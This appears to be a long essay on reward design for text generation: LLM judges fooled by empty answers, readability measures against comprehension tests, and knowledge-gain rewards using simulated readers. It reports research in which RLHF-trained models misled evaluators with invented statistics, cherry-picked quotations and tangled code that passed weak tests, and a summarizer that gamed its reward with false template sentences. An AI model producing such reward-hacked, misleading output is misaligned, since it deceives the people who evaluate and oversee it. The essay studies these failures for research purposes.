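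Zhao and colleagues tried to fix this by training judges to reject empty answers. They took 20,000 questions from a judge's existing training set of 160,000 examples, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically describes the planned approach. They labelled these sentences NO and trained two judges on the combined data. The smaller judge accepted none of the ten responses on the questions in the table. On a harder set, it accepted a colon 2.9% of the time, and the larger judge accepted a comma 5.1% of the time. The smaller judge's verdicts on ordinary answers still agreed closely with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the extra negative examples had not made it too strict.

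Asking judges to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help. Hiding the question from the judge helped considerably. This may be because a judge that sees the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the reference, and replies YES without giving enough weight to the response. That would also fit the paper's finding that larger judges are often more vulnerable than smaller ones.

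### When raters believe a wrong answer

A colon can fool an LLM judge, though it doesn't fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on human preferences could lead models to give wrong answers that people accept. They compared two seven-billion-parameter models before and after such training.

One model answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for each choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the passage available. Reading the whole passage at an ordinary speed would take about fifteen minutes. The other model wrote Python programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write tests and run the code. Evaluators earned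 more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. They had noticed that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests for a program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

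| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators made an effort, using the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training and spending slightly longer on the programs afterwards (558 seconds, up from 540). With the specialised reward model, their judgements were worse than chance.

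Approval of both the arguments and the programs rose after training, although the arguments had become easier to follow and the programs harder. The arguments misled people partly because they were better written. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators spotted easily. After training, its arguments were consistent and contained invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators who could no longer follow the code relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

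### Missing stories in the Wen experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. The training program cut the stories off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story. Usually neither the generator nor the reward model could tell which option was right, so training could improve little besides how convincing the arguments sounded. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original setup, the generator gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

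They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full stories and used a newer generator that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the new generator but removed the stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing stories explain most of the failure to learn, but not the whole difference between the two experiments.

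Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also have limited information. But their paper never mentions that the reward models had no access to the stories, and a developer who wanted correct answers would normally treat this as a bug. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human study or retrain with the specialised reward model. They found that the code for the programming experiment had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun that experiment either. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but question how often ordinary training does so.

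The objection greatly weakens the claim that standard training produces misleading models. But the evaluators did approve more wrong answers, and the flaw makes the result a fairly clear example of rewarding polish without content. A reward model that can't check an argument against its source can reward only the argument itself, and people in a hurry then believed what the generator wrote. Anyone who uses a reward model to score summaries or explanations without showing it the source material is using the same setup.

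### Liking an answer and believing it

The long answers that Singhal and colleagues studied and the false arguments in Wen's experiment both earned a high reward, but only the false arguments misled raters. A rater who likes long answers can see the length and would probably make the same choice again if told about it, whereas a misled rater wanted the right answer and thought they had chosen it. Wen and colleagues make the same distinction, classing the length result as unintended but not misleading, and they point out that developers can usually catch such problems by reading a few examples. When an answer is misleading, however, the developers who read it may believe it too.

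The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't distinguish between raters who choose a longer answer because they enjoy detail and raters who choose a false answer because they believe it. If 60% of raters prefer an answer for either reason, its reward rises by 0.405 relative to the alternative. A developer could separate the two groups by showing raters the correct answer after their first choice and asking them to choose again. Those who liked the style would mostly keep their choice, while those who had believed a false claim would mostly change it. The two reasons can overlap, because some people take length itself as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

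Developers can correct for length by measuring and subtracting it, as ODIN does, or by balancing the data, but a false but consistent argument has no such feature to subtract. Adding more raters can make matters worse. If three people judged each wrong answer independently and the majority decided, then with the 41.0% error rate from before training with Wen's specialised reward model, the panel would approve about 37% of the wrong answers, fewer than a single evaluator would. With the 65.1% rate from after training, it would approve about 72%, more than a single evaluator would. Each rater would need a better chance of noticing the error to bring that figure down, for example through having enough time to read the story.

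## How do comprehensibility measures differ from tests of what a reader has just understood?

Besides asking readers which of two answers they prefer, developers can ask them how hard a text was, time their reading, or take the text away and ask questions about it. Psychologists have used these methods on human writing for decades, and the results often disagree, so it matters which method a reward is modeled on.

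This invented leaflet for a patient with asthma will serve to compare them:

> Your brown inhaler prevents asthma attacks by calming swelling in your airways. It takes days to work, so use it every morning and evening, even when you feel well. It will not stop an attack that has started. For that, use your blue inhaler.

A copy with "brown" and "blue" swapped would be just as easy to read, but a patient who followed it while struggling to breathe would use an inhaler that takes days to work.

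### Wording, statements and situation

Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, describe reading as work at several levels. The reader first processes the words and phrases, then builds a *textbase*, a network of the text's statements. To understand more deeply, the reader combines the textbase with prior knowledge to form a *situation model*, a mental model of what the text describes. In their example, a turtle sits on a log in one sentence and a fish swims under the log in the next. Readers conclude at once that the turtle was above the fish, although neither sentence mentions this.

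A patient who remembers only the leaflet's wording can repeat "It takes days to work". One with a good textbase can explain in her own words that the brown inhaler is for daily use. With a situation model, she can work out that if she hasn't used it for a month, a puff just before a run won't protect her on that run. Kintsch and Rawson make the same point with a text about heart valves. A reader who has only the textbase can say that the passage was about valves, and perhaps recite it, but can't make correct inferences about how the heart works.

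### Eight ways to test one leaflet

The measures below run roughly from the furthest from the reader's mind to the closest.

| Measure | What it would record for the leaflet | Cost | Level it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability formula | 11 words per sentence and 1.36 syllables per word, which give a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 4.8 | A fraction of a second | None, since nobody reads the text |
| Rated ease | A patient's rating from "very easy" to "very hard" | A few seconds after reading | None directly, only an impression |
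| Cloze test | Which deleted words a patient can restore | A few minutes | Mostly wording, sometimes statements |
| Reading time and eye movements | About 11 seconds of reading, with pauses and backward glances | For eye movements, a tracker and usually a laboratory | Effort at any level, but not whether it succeeded |
| Questions with the text in view | Whether a patient can find out when to use each inhaler | A minute or two, plus writing the questions | Statements, or the situation if the question needs an inference |
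| Questions without the text | Whether a patient still knows this after the leaflet has gone | The same | The same, with memory added |
| Free recall | Everything a patient can write down unprompted | Several minutes, plus people to mark it | Mostly statements |
| Delayed test | What a patient still knows a week later | A second session with the same patient | Depends on the questions |

The faulty copy also gets a grade of 4.8, because "brown" and "blue" have one syllable each. Patients new to inhalers would presumably find it as easy as the correct copy, read it as fast and fill in its blanks as well. Questions are the cheapest measure in the table that would reliably expose the mistake, and only if someone had written the answer key from correct information. A patient who understood the faulty copy perfectly would then get the answers wrong.

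In a *cloze test*, which dates from 1953, the reader restores deleted words, usually every fifth one. In the leaflet these are "asthma", "in", "days", "it", "even", "It", "attack" and "that". Someone who knows nothing about inhalers could fill in "in", "it" and "even" from the grammar alone. That is three of the eight words, or 37.5%, and *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982) gives 38% as the score that researchers consider adequate. Deleting every fifth word starting with the second would make a much better test, because it would remove "brown" and "not". Testers can prepare five versions so that every word is missing from one of them.

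Eye movements show where a reader slowed down, but not why. Skipping words and rarely looking back usually mean that a text is easy, but they can also mean that the reader is in a hurry. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that people under time pressure skipped more words and looked back less, but also answered fewer questions correctly and recalled less.

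Comprehension questions can also mismeasure understanding. A patient who can see the leaflet can answer "When should you use the brown inhaler?" by finding "brown" and copying the next mention of a time. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) shortened their texts after a pilot study because they thought long ones might turn a comprehension test into a search. Taking the leaflet away prevents searching, but a patient who has had asthma for twenty years can answer without having read it. Testers can ask the same questions before and after reading and count only the improvement, but the first round of questions shows readers what to look for.

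Free recall gives no such hints and offers no options to guess from, but readers decide when to stop writing. A patient who writes "brown twice a day, blue for attacks" about her inhalers has learned what she most needs to know, although a marker who counts facts would credit her with only two.

### Six grades easier and hardly better understood

The US Navy, like developers of text generators, produced far too much text to test on its readers. Duffy and U'Ren report that it added or revised about 400,000 pages of technical manuals a year. The armed services therefore increasingly required manuals to meet a readability score. This requirement assumes that using familiar words and simple sentences to improve the score also makes the text easier to understand.

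To test that assumption, Duffy and U'Ren rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test. One version replaced uncommon words with ones from lists of common words. Another split the sentences into simple sentences with at most two phrases each. A third did both. The average Flesch–Kincaid grade was 11.5 for the originals, 10.1 with simpler words, 7.3 with simpler sentences and 5.5 with both. Navy recruits then read one of the four versions.

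| Recruits | Test | Largest gain reported |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | Saw the questions before reading, answered them afterwards | Simpler words: 60.0% → 63.3% correct |
| 571 | Questions beside the text, with little time | Simpler words, weakest readers: 26.0% → 30.7% correct |
| 124 | Cloze | Simpler words and sentences: about 1.5 points, not significant |
| 244 | Saw the questions only after the text had gone | Simpler words, weaker readers: 13% |

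All the significant gains in comprehension came from simplifying the words, which lowered the grade level by less than a year and a half. Simplifying the sentences lowered it by more than four years but never produced a significant gain. Some of the gains from simpler words may have come from the test itself, because the researchers simplified the words in the questions as well as in the passages.

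Duffy and U'Ren considered only the weaker readers' gain in the last experiment large enough to matter in practice. They suggest that familiar words help people organise and store a text when they don't know what they will have to remember. Someone looking for one fact doesn't need to do this.

Duffy and U'Ren also checked whether the questions were too crude to detect differences in difficulty. Among the eight original passages, the correlation between a passage's grade and the number of correct answers was −0.70 in the first experiment and −0.57 in the last, so recruits did better on passages with lower grades. Eight passages are very few, but the correlations were even stronger among the fully simplified versions (−0.77 and −0.84). The formula could therefore roughly rank different passages by difficulty, yet lowering a passage's grade hardly helped anyone understand it. Duffy and U'Ren's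 explanation is that careful writers use simple words and also organise their material well and give examples.

This distinction matters for a reward because GRPO compares several texts about the same inhaler, and the reward has to show which is clearest. Being able to rank a leaflet above a legal contract does not help with that.

### Formulas and eye movements

Rudolf Flesch wrote in 1948 that data on how easily adults read a passage would be far better than children's test answers, but that no such data existed. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) report such data in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* for 638 adults, 278 of whom spoke English as a second language. The participants read paragraphs from 30 Guardian articles, half in the original and half in versions that language teachers had simplified. A camera recorded how long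 they looked at each word, which words they skipped and how often they looked back.

For each pair of versions, the team calculated how much the simplification changed a readability score and how much it changed people's eye movements. A good score should improve most where reading difficulty fell most. They tested six traditional formulas, including Flesch–Kincaid, as well as newer statistical models, two commercial systems used in education and six large language models, including GPT-5. The correlations were mostly low and often not significant, and the newer methods did no better than the old ones.

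When the team instead compared scores across different texts, most methods looked better, especially the traditional formulas. This resembles Duffy and U'Ren's result. A formula partly measures the topic, which doesn't vary when both versions cover the same news story.

Simple properties of words predicted eye movements better. *Surprisal*, the measure of unpredictability that Nik Khah and Bahreini applied to stories, was the best predictor overall. Gruteke Klein and colleagues recommend using it more widely to assess readability. Using it as the only reward would be risky, because platitudes are also predictable. A generator could lower the surprisal of its text by explaining an unfamiliar drug in familiar words, or by not mentioning the drug.

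Reading ease also differs from comprehension. The simplified articles saved native speakers about 12 milliseconds per word and other readers about 32. For a 44-word leaflet, that would be roughly half a second and 1.4 seconds. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite several studies in which native speakers read one version much more easily than another but understood both about equally well. A skilled reader can often make up for awkward writing with a little more effort, and the difference then appears in eye movements but not in answers to comprehension questions.

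### Perceived and actual difficulty

Duffy and U'Ren changed the grade a lot and comprehension very little. Leroy, Endicott and colleagues (2013) found nearly the reverse in *User Evaluation of the Effects of a Text Simplification Algorithm*. Their program marked words that were rare on the web and suggested easier synonyms or explanations. A medical librarian used its suggestions to rewrite Wikipedia's introductions to asthma and liver cirrhosis. She could replace a word with a synonym, but to preserve information she had to add longer explanations alongside the original words. The texts grew by about a third.

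Ninety-nine people recruited online each read the original text on one topic and the simplified text on the other. The team distinguished *perceived difficulty*, how hard a text looks to readers, from *actual difficulty*, which they measured with questions and recall.

| Measure | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 14.2 | 14.0 |
| Perceived difficulty, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard) | 3.2 | 2.3 |
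| Correct answers with the text in view | 52% | 63% |
| Improvement from before to after reading, without the text | 9 points | 18 points |
| Facts listed in free recall | 4.66 | 5.04 (not significant) |

A reward based on the grade would have given almost no credit for a change that doubled what people learned. The reward from the patient-education study also deducted points for medical terms, which the librarian often kept and explained, so it might have discouraged the change.

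The ratings moved in the same direction as the answers, but the two results are less comparable than they appear in the table. People rated five separate snippets, not the articles they had answered questions about, and they saw both versions of each snippet together, which makes differences in wording very easy to notice. Leroy and colleagues suspect that the weak free-recall result arose partly because participants stopped once they had listed what seemed like enough facts. Even the free-recall test was immediate, since participants wrote their lists near the end of a session that lasted 33 minutes on average.

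A later experiment shows that ratings can improve with little change in comprehension. In *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics* (2022), readers rated the original texts 2.28 for ease on average and the simplified ones 2.55, on a four-point scale, a significant difference. But there was no significant difference on either question they answered while reading, or on four of the five true-or-false questions they answered afterwards.

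On the fifth, 78% of those with the simplified text answered correctly after reading, compared with 52% of the others. Before reading, the figures were 59% and 33%, so both groups improved by 19 points. Testing people only after reading would have made the existing 26-point gap look like a benefit of the simplification. Readers of the simplified text did better on one multiple-choice question, by 57% to 37%, so the simplification may have helped with some points.

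### A simplifier that improved understanding

The strongest evidence that automatic rewriting can help people understand a text comes from Guidroz and colleagues at Google. They prompted Gemini, Google's language model, to simplify texts while losing as little information as possible. One model rated the readability of each rewritten text from 1 to 10. Another split the original into separate claims, looked for each one in the new version, and assigned penalty points for errors, such as 2 for losing a whole claim and 4 for adding a false one. A prompt's score was its average readability rating minus a tenth of its average penalty. Gemini revised the prompt 824 times to raise this score, and the researchers then chose one of the best versions.

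Developers often stop after reporting the improved score, but the Google team also tested the result on 4,563 people, using 31 texts on medicine, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and technology. They excluded people with a background in the subject. Participants saw the original, the simplified version or both, and answered two five-option questions per text. Only some could look back at the text. The researchers had written the questions without seeing the simplified versions, so a rewrite that dropped an important detail would have lowered its readers' scores.

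With the text in view, people answered 44.3% of the questions correctly after reading the originals and 48.2% after reading the simplified versions, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Assuming people guessed at random among the five options when they didn't know an answer, they knew about 30% of the answers with the original texts and 35% with the simplified ones. Without the text in view, accuracy fell by up to about 9 points in both groups, but the gain from simplification remained about 4 points.

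The gain for biomedical articles was 14.6 points. The largest improvement, 38 points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines scarring with emphysema. The original text described "unexpectedly preserved lung volumes" and impaired gas exchange. The simplified text explained emphysema as damage to the air sacs and said that the lungs cannot exchange gases properly.

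This result seems to contradict Duffy and U'Ren, but the two studies found similar average gains. Simplifying the words raised the recruits' scores by 3.3 points in the first experiment, which Duffy and U'Ren dismissed as unimportant. Google's average gain was 3.9 points, and a sample about twenty times as large makes it much more certain. The Google study also found a large gain on medical articles, where the originals were full of terms that most readers don't know. Its rewrites explained those terms, as Leroy's librarian did, while the recruits' passages only had common words in place of uncommon ones. My best guess is that the added explanations caused the large gain, but neither study tested them separately from shorter sentences and simpler words.

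Paid survey participants have little reason to read carefully, and Guidroz and colleagues think this lowered scores in every group. Accuracy on some questions fell after simplification, and they can't yet tell whether the rewrites distorted the text or the drops were due to chance.

### When a less connected text teaches more

All these studies average over readers, which can hide opposite effects on different readers. A text is *cohesive* when it makes the links between its statements explicit, for instance with connecting words and repeated terms. McNamara and colleagues (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, gave school students science texts that differed in cohesion and tested the students with free recall, written questions and a task of sorting key words into groups.

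Students who knew little about the subject did better with the cohesive text. Those who knew more did better with the least cohesive one, but only on measures that depend on the situation model, such as inference questions and the sorting task, and not on free recall or questions about explicit statements. The researchers think knowledgeable readers built a better model of the situation because they had to work out the missing connections. Newcomers can't do this, because the knowledge they need isn't in the text or in their memory.

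The leaflet makes one such connection in "It takes days to work, so use it every morning and evening". Removing "so" and starting a new sentence at "Use" lowers the Flesch–Kincaid grade from 4.8 to 4.0. An experienced patient would supply the missing reason without noticing, but a new patient might read the two sentences as unrelated and stop using the inhaler on feeling better. The formula therefore rates the split version as easier to read, although it is probably worse for the new patient, who most needs the leaflet.

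In data from McNamara's research that Bai and colleagues analysed, people remembered 43% of the statements in cohesive texts and 35% in less cohesive ones. A developer who rewarded recall alone would therefore favour cohesion for everybody and miss any benefit that experts get from filling gaps. McNamara also concluded, from research with fourth-grade children, that adding connecting words without explanations was unlikely to help young readers with difficult texts.

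### Felt understanding

Guidroz and colleagues conclude that an improvement in readers' confidence is not a good proxy for an improvement in their comprehension, although self-reports are more convenient than questions because nobody has to write an answer key. They collected both, asking participants to rate their confidence on a five-point scale after each answer. Simplifying the text raised average confidence by 0.24 points, and participants rated the task 0.33 points easier. Confidence rose significantly for biology and for literature and philosophy, but the paper highlights gains in accuracy only for other subjects.

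Psychologists call the extreme case the *illusion of knowing*. In 1982 Arthur Glenberg and colleagues gave people passages containing contradictions and found that readers often missed the contradiction but reported understanding the passage well. Readers have to notice that something is wrong to feel confused, and a smooth text gives them little reason to check. The evaluators who approved a trained model's consistent but false arguments may have had the same problem.

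How easy text is to read can also affect how well people expect to remember it. Matthew Rhodes and Alan Castel reported in 2008 that people expected to remember words in large type better than words in small type, although they recalled both about equally well. A reward based on how much readers think they have learned could therefore rise when only the presentation changes.

In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that people solved more trick mathematics problems when the font was hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty made them think more carefully. In 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. So there is little reason to make a text harder to read in the hope that people will think more. This doesn't rule out the benefit of missing connections for knowledgeable readers, since working out a connection requires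 thinking about the content and deciphering a font does not.

People can even find meaning in randomly generated sentences. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate the profundity of sentences that a program had assembled at random from buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The average rating was about 2.6, on a scale where 2 meant "somewhat profound" and 3 "fairly profound". Participants could rate a sentence as profound without claiming to understand it, and some may have supplied their own interpretation. But using such ratings as a reward signal would still give a generator some reward for meaningless sentences. Most participants would presumably have had no answer to a comprehension question such as "What would be different if this sentence were false?"

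### What an immediate test leaves out

A patient who answers every question correctly one minute after reading a leaflet may still pick up the wrong inhaler a month later. The studies by Duffy and U'Ren, by Leroy, and by Guidroz all tested people in the same session as the reading. Even when readers could no longer see the text, the studies measured what they retained after minutes at most.

Scores on a test taken right after reading don't always predict later ones. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it recalled more (81% compared with 75%), but a week later they recalled less (42% compared with 56%). A higher immediate score is therefore not enough to establish better learning, though the experiment compared ways of studying and doesn't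 show that the ranking of two versions of a text would reverse in the same way.

It is difficult to measure both immediate understanding and later memory, because answering questions straight after reading can itself strengthen memory. A patient who is tested immediately on an inhaler leaflet may remember it better a week later than one who only read it. To isolate the leaflet's effect, researchers would need to test one group immediately and another only after the delay. They would also need a third group that never saw the leaflet, because patients can learn from talking to pharmacists and using their inhalers in the meantime.

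Delayed tests are too slow to guide every step of training. The modest run described earlier had 400 steps and would take nearly eight years if the scores for each step took a week. Developers could still give a few hundred readers texts from the finished generator and from its starting model, then test them a week later. If the finished generator's advantage on immediate questions had disappeared by then, developers would know that their reward had favoured texts that help readers answer questions right away but not remember more a week later.

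## Can a reader's understanding itself be the reward?

Questions that a reader answers straight after reading are quick enough to use as a reward, at least if a program does the reading. For the leaflet about inhalers, the scheme would have five steps:

1. A person or a language model writes questions from a trusted source, such as the doctor's instructions, and records the right answers.
2. A reader answers the questions before seeing the leaflet.
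3. The reader reads the leaflet and hands it back.
4. The reader answers the same questions again.
5. The reward is the share of right answers after reading minus the share before.

If a patient already knew which inhaler was which and then believed the copy with the colours swapped, they would do worse the second time, so that copy would get a negative reward.

The four warnings for the shed door show what this does in training. Suppose the questions are whether the generator may run in the shed, what makes it dangerous, whether the danger has a smell, and where the generator should go. The reader can answer only the first question beforehand.

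| Warning | Right before | Right after | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Generator inside shed make gas no smell, you die, put outside." | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | +1.61 |
| "Don't run generator in here, gas will kill." | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.23 |
| "Never run the generator in this shed: the fumes can kill you." | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.23 |
| "Safety is a shared journey that begins with thoughtful, informed choices." | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.15 |

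The platitude, which scored highest for polish, now loses the most probability. But the clumsy warning gains probability at the expense of the grammatical one, because the reward depends only on what the reader learned.

Under GRPO, the test before reading doesn't change the advantages if the same reader scores all four warnings, because subtracting 0.25 from each score leaves their differences and standard deviation unchanged. The earlier test matters when developers compare texts on different topics or use different readers. Developers can also use it to find questions that are useless because everybody can already answer them.

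### Filling in the blanks

Developers first tried rewards of this kind on summaries. According to *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021), Paulus and colleagues (2018) trained a summarizer to share as many word sequences as possible with human-written summaries, and got unreadable text. Arumae and Liu (2018) turned human summaries into fill-in-the-blank questions and used them to train a system that picks sentences from a document. Scialom and colleagues (2019) had one model write full questions about the document and another answer them from the summary.

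The Summary Loop (2020) needs neither human summaries nor full questions. A program blanks out the 15 most characteristic words of a news article wherever they occur, and a small language model predicts the missing words using the generated summary. Because the blanks are in the article rather than the summary, this cloze test measures how much of the article the summary helps to recover, not how predictable the summary is.

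The model can guess some words from the rest of the article, so the score subtracts those guesses:

coverage = share of blanks filled with the summary − share filled without it

Without a summary, the model restored 33.4% of the missing words. With human summaries averaging 46 words, it restored 72.6%. The difference, a coverage of 0.39, is already a measure of what a reader gains from reading, with a model as the reader.

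Laban and colleagues set the reward at five times the coverage score plus a fluency score, because coverage alone does not reward punctuation or pronouns. The generator still learned shortcuts. One was to write every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z", using names from the article. The resulting statements were often false. The team therefore deducted points whenever the same word appeared in the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries. It also penalised repeated three-word sequences and unfinished sentences.

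The finished generator's summaries reached a coverage of 0.404 with an average of 47 words, compared with 0.392 and 58.5 words for the human summaries in that comparison. But when one of the researchers checked 200 of the generated summaries, 24% contradicted the article and 18% contained a badly formed sentence. The test rewards words that help fill the blanks, which they can do even when the summary connects them wrongly. One summary about the Chilean president contained the claim that "Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit" and had a coverage of 0.33. A shorter summary with the correct fact, that he had cancelled the summit, scored 0.22.

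In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to simplification. A simplified paragraph should keep nearly everything, so they blanked out all the content words, about 40% of the text. They combined this coverage score with a fluency score and a simplicity score that included a target Flesch–Kincaid grade. They illustrated the effect of removing a score with a paragraph about a Mars rover that had completed 3,000 days on the planet. Without the fluency score, the generator chopped the paragraph into fragments with surplus full stops. Without the coverage score, it mentioned a milestone but left out the 3,000 days.

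They then tested the simplified texts on people, who answered questions about short news documents and had to try again after a wrong answer. Those with simplified texts finished 18% faster on average than those with the originals, and were about as accurate. The study came after training, so people's answers never influenced the generator. Encouragingly, a reward based on filling in blanks led to texts that saved people time, but readers may find answers sooner without understanding more.

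### KnowledgeGain

*KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) returned to the full scheme, with questions before and after reading, and applied it to news articles about scientific papers. For each paper, a language model writes six questions from the abstract: two true-or-false questions, two multiple-choice questions about stated facts, and two questions that require an inference. Each has an "I do not know" option, which counts as wrong but is recorded separately so that researchers can tell a gap in knowledge from a mistaken belief.

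The metric has two versions:

raw gain = after − before

normalised gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The normalised version divides what readers learned by what they still had to learn. Three invented readers show the difference:

| Right before | Right after | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | −0.17 | −1.00 |

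The second reader learned everything left to learn and gets full credit. But a single slip by the third reader, who knew almost everything beforehand, cancels out that credit. Normalised gain is also undefined for a reader who gets every answer right before reading.

To validate the metric, Soós and colleagues gave 30 science and engineering students material on 30 topics, in the form of news articles, abstracts or posts on X. Scores rose by 58.6 percentage points with articles, 54.0 with abstracts and 26.7 with posts. The difference between articles and abstracts was not significant. Students spent an average of 168 seconds on an article, 92 on an abstract and 36 on a post, so posts produced the largest gain per second and articles the smallest. A reward based on gain alone doesn't account for reading time, and a simulated reader won't give up on a long text as a person might.

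### A model that forgets like a student

A language model makes an unrealistic student because it answers too many questions correctly. When gpt-4o-mini answered the questions directly, it got 91.6% right and never chose "I do not know". The students got 35.2% right and chose "I do not know" for 24.1%. Soós and colleagues added four components to make the model more like the students.

Each simulated reader's prompt describes one of five personas, in proportions estimated from the students' answers. Of 30 readers, eight are "heavy abstainers", who choose "I do not know" unless the answer is instantly obvious. Four are "overconfident misreaders", who tend to swap one detail of what they read for another.

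After reading the article, the model writes two short versions of what this reader might remember and gives each a probability. The program uses those probabilities to pick one at random as the memory trace, and the model has to answer from it without the article.

Before reading, the model checks whether a question concerns something familiar. If the subject is too technical, the model abstains and the program records "I do not know".

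With verbalised probabilities, the model states a probability for each option, such as 50% for the first, 20% for the second and 30% for "I do not know". The program then draws one answer using those probabilities. If the model picked an option itself, a hundred simulated readers might all pick the same one.

The table shows the results as the team added these components one at a time. The last column gives the correlation between simulated and human gains.

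| Reader | Right | Wrong | "I do not know" | Correlation with human gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% | |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | −0.06 |
| With personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | −0.04 |
| With a memory trace as well | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 0.07 |
| With "I do not know" as well | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 0.27 |
| With verbalised probabilities as well | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.26 |

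Telling the model to act like a student changed almost nothing. Permission to abstain and the stated probabilities accounted for most of the improvement, and brought the overall percentages close to the students' (a KL divergence of 0.02). But a program could match those percentages by giving the right answer to a random 35% of the questions. The model often got different questions right than the students did, so its answers to individual questions still differed greatly from theirs (a KL divergence of 1.93).

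The personas could also distort a reward. Some of their instructions describe exact numbers, dates and names as easy to misremember. A generator trained to inform these readers might learn that omitting such details barely lowers its reward, even when a human reader would remember them.

Simulating readers also takes many model calls. Each simulated reader needs up to four calls per question, so five readers answering six questions each need up to 120 calls for one article. The modest training run described earlier, with 102,400 texts, would need up to about 12 million.

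### What people learned from the filtered articles

Soós and colleagues used the simulated gain to filter training data, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. They collected 2,747 abstracts with questions and several model-written news articles for each, kept the articles with a positive simulated gain, and trained a four-billion-parameter model to imitate them. On 300 new abstracts, this model's articles had an average simulated gain of 0.168, compared with 0.149 for articles from a model trained without the filter.

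They then tested the generator with people recruited online, in 640 readings across 20 topics. The comparison system was the same four-billion-parameter model without this training, prompted to draft an article and then revise it as an editor.

| Measure | Draft and revise | Trained on filtered articles | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before reading | 0.410 | 0.424 | +0.014 | |
| Right after reading | 0.855 | 0.881 | +0.026 | .032 |
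| Raw gain | 0.446 | 0.457 | +0.011 | .695 |
| Normalised gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | +0.058 | .048 |
| Simulated normalised gain | 0.330 | 0.378 | +0.048 | .040 |

The result depends on the measure. People answered more questions correctly after reading the new articles, but about half of that lead existed before they read anything. The difference in raw gain is one extra correct answer for every 15 people who take the six-question test, and it could easily be due to chance. Normalised gain, the study's main measure, only just reached significance in the first analysis. A second analysis, which accounted for differences between participants and topics, gave p = .015. It excluded 62 readings in which the person already knew every answer.

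A larger problem is that the human study can't isolate the effect of the filter. The new generator was trained on a large collection of news articles and the comparison system was not, and this difference in training alone might explain the result. The simulated reader compared the new generator with one trained on unfiltered data, but people never read articles by the unfiltered version.

Where the new articles did help, they tended to state facts that the others left implicit. One question was whether Yellowstone eruptions in a certain period commonly produced rock intermediate between basalt and rhyolite. Both articles discussed basalt and rhyolite, but only the new one mentioned that the intermediate type was absent.

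People also compared the articles side by side, with the abstract available, and preferred the new ones 87% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model would convert that to a reward difference of about 1.9, which is large for articles that taught people only slightly more. People gave accuracy as their reason in 62% of cases, so polish alone doesn't explain these preferences.

### Cheaper predictors of learning

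If an existing score predicted how much people learn, nobody would need a simulated reader. Soós and colleagues tested ten scores on 40 articles from the human study. Their rank correlations with normalised gain were:

| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Word overlap with the abstract (BLEU and three versions of ROUGE) | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Similarity of meaning to the abstract (BERTScore) | 0.23 |
| LLM judge: accuracy | 0.29 |
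| LLM judge: clarity | 0.09 |
| LLM judge: relevance | 0.03 |
| LLM judge: completeness | −0.02 |
| LLM judge: expected knowledge gain | 0.17 |

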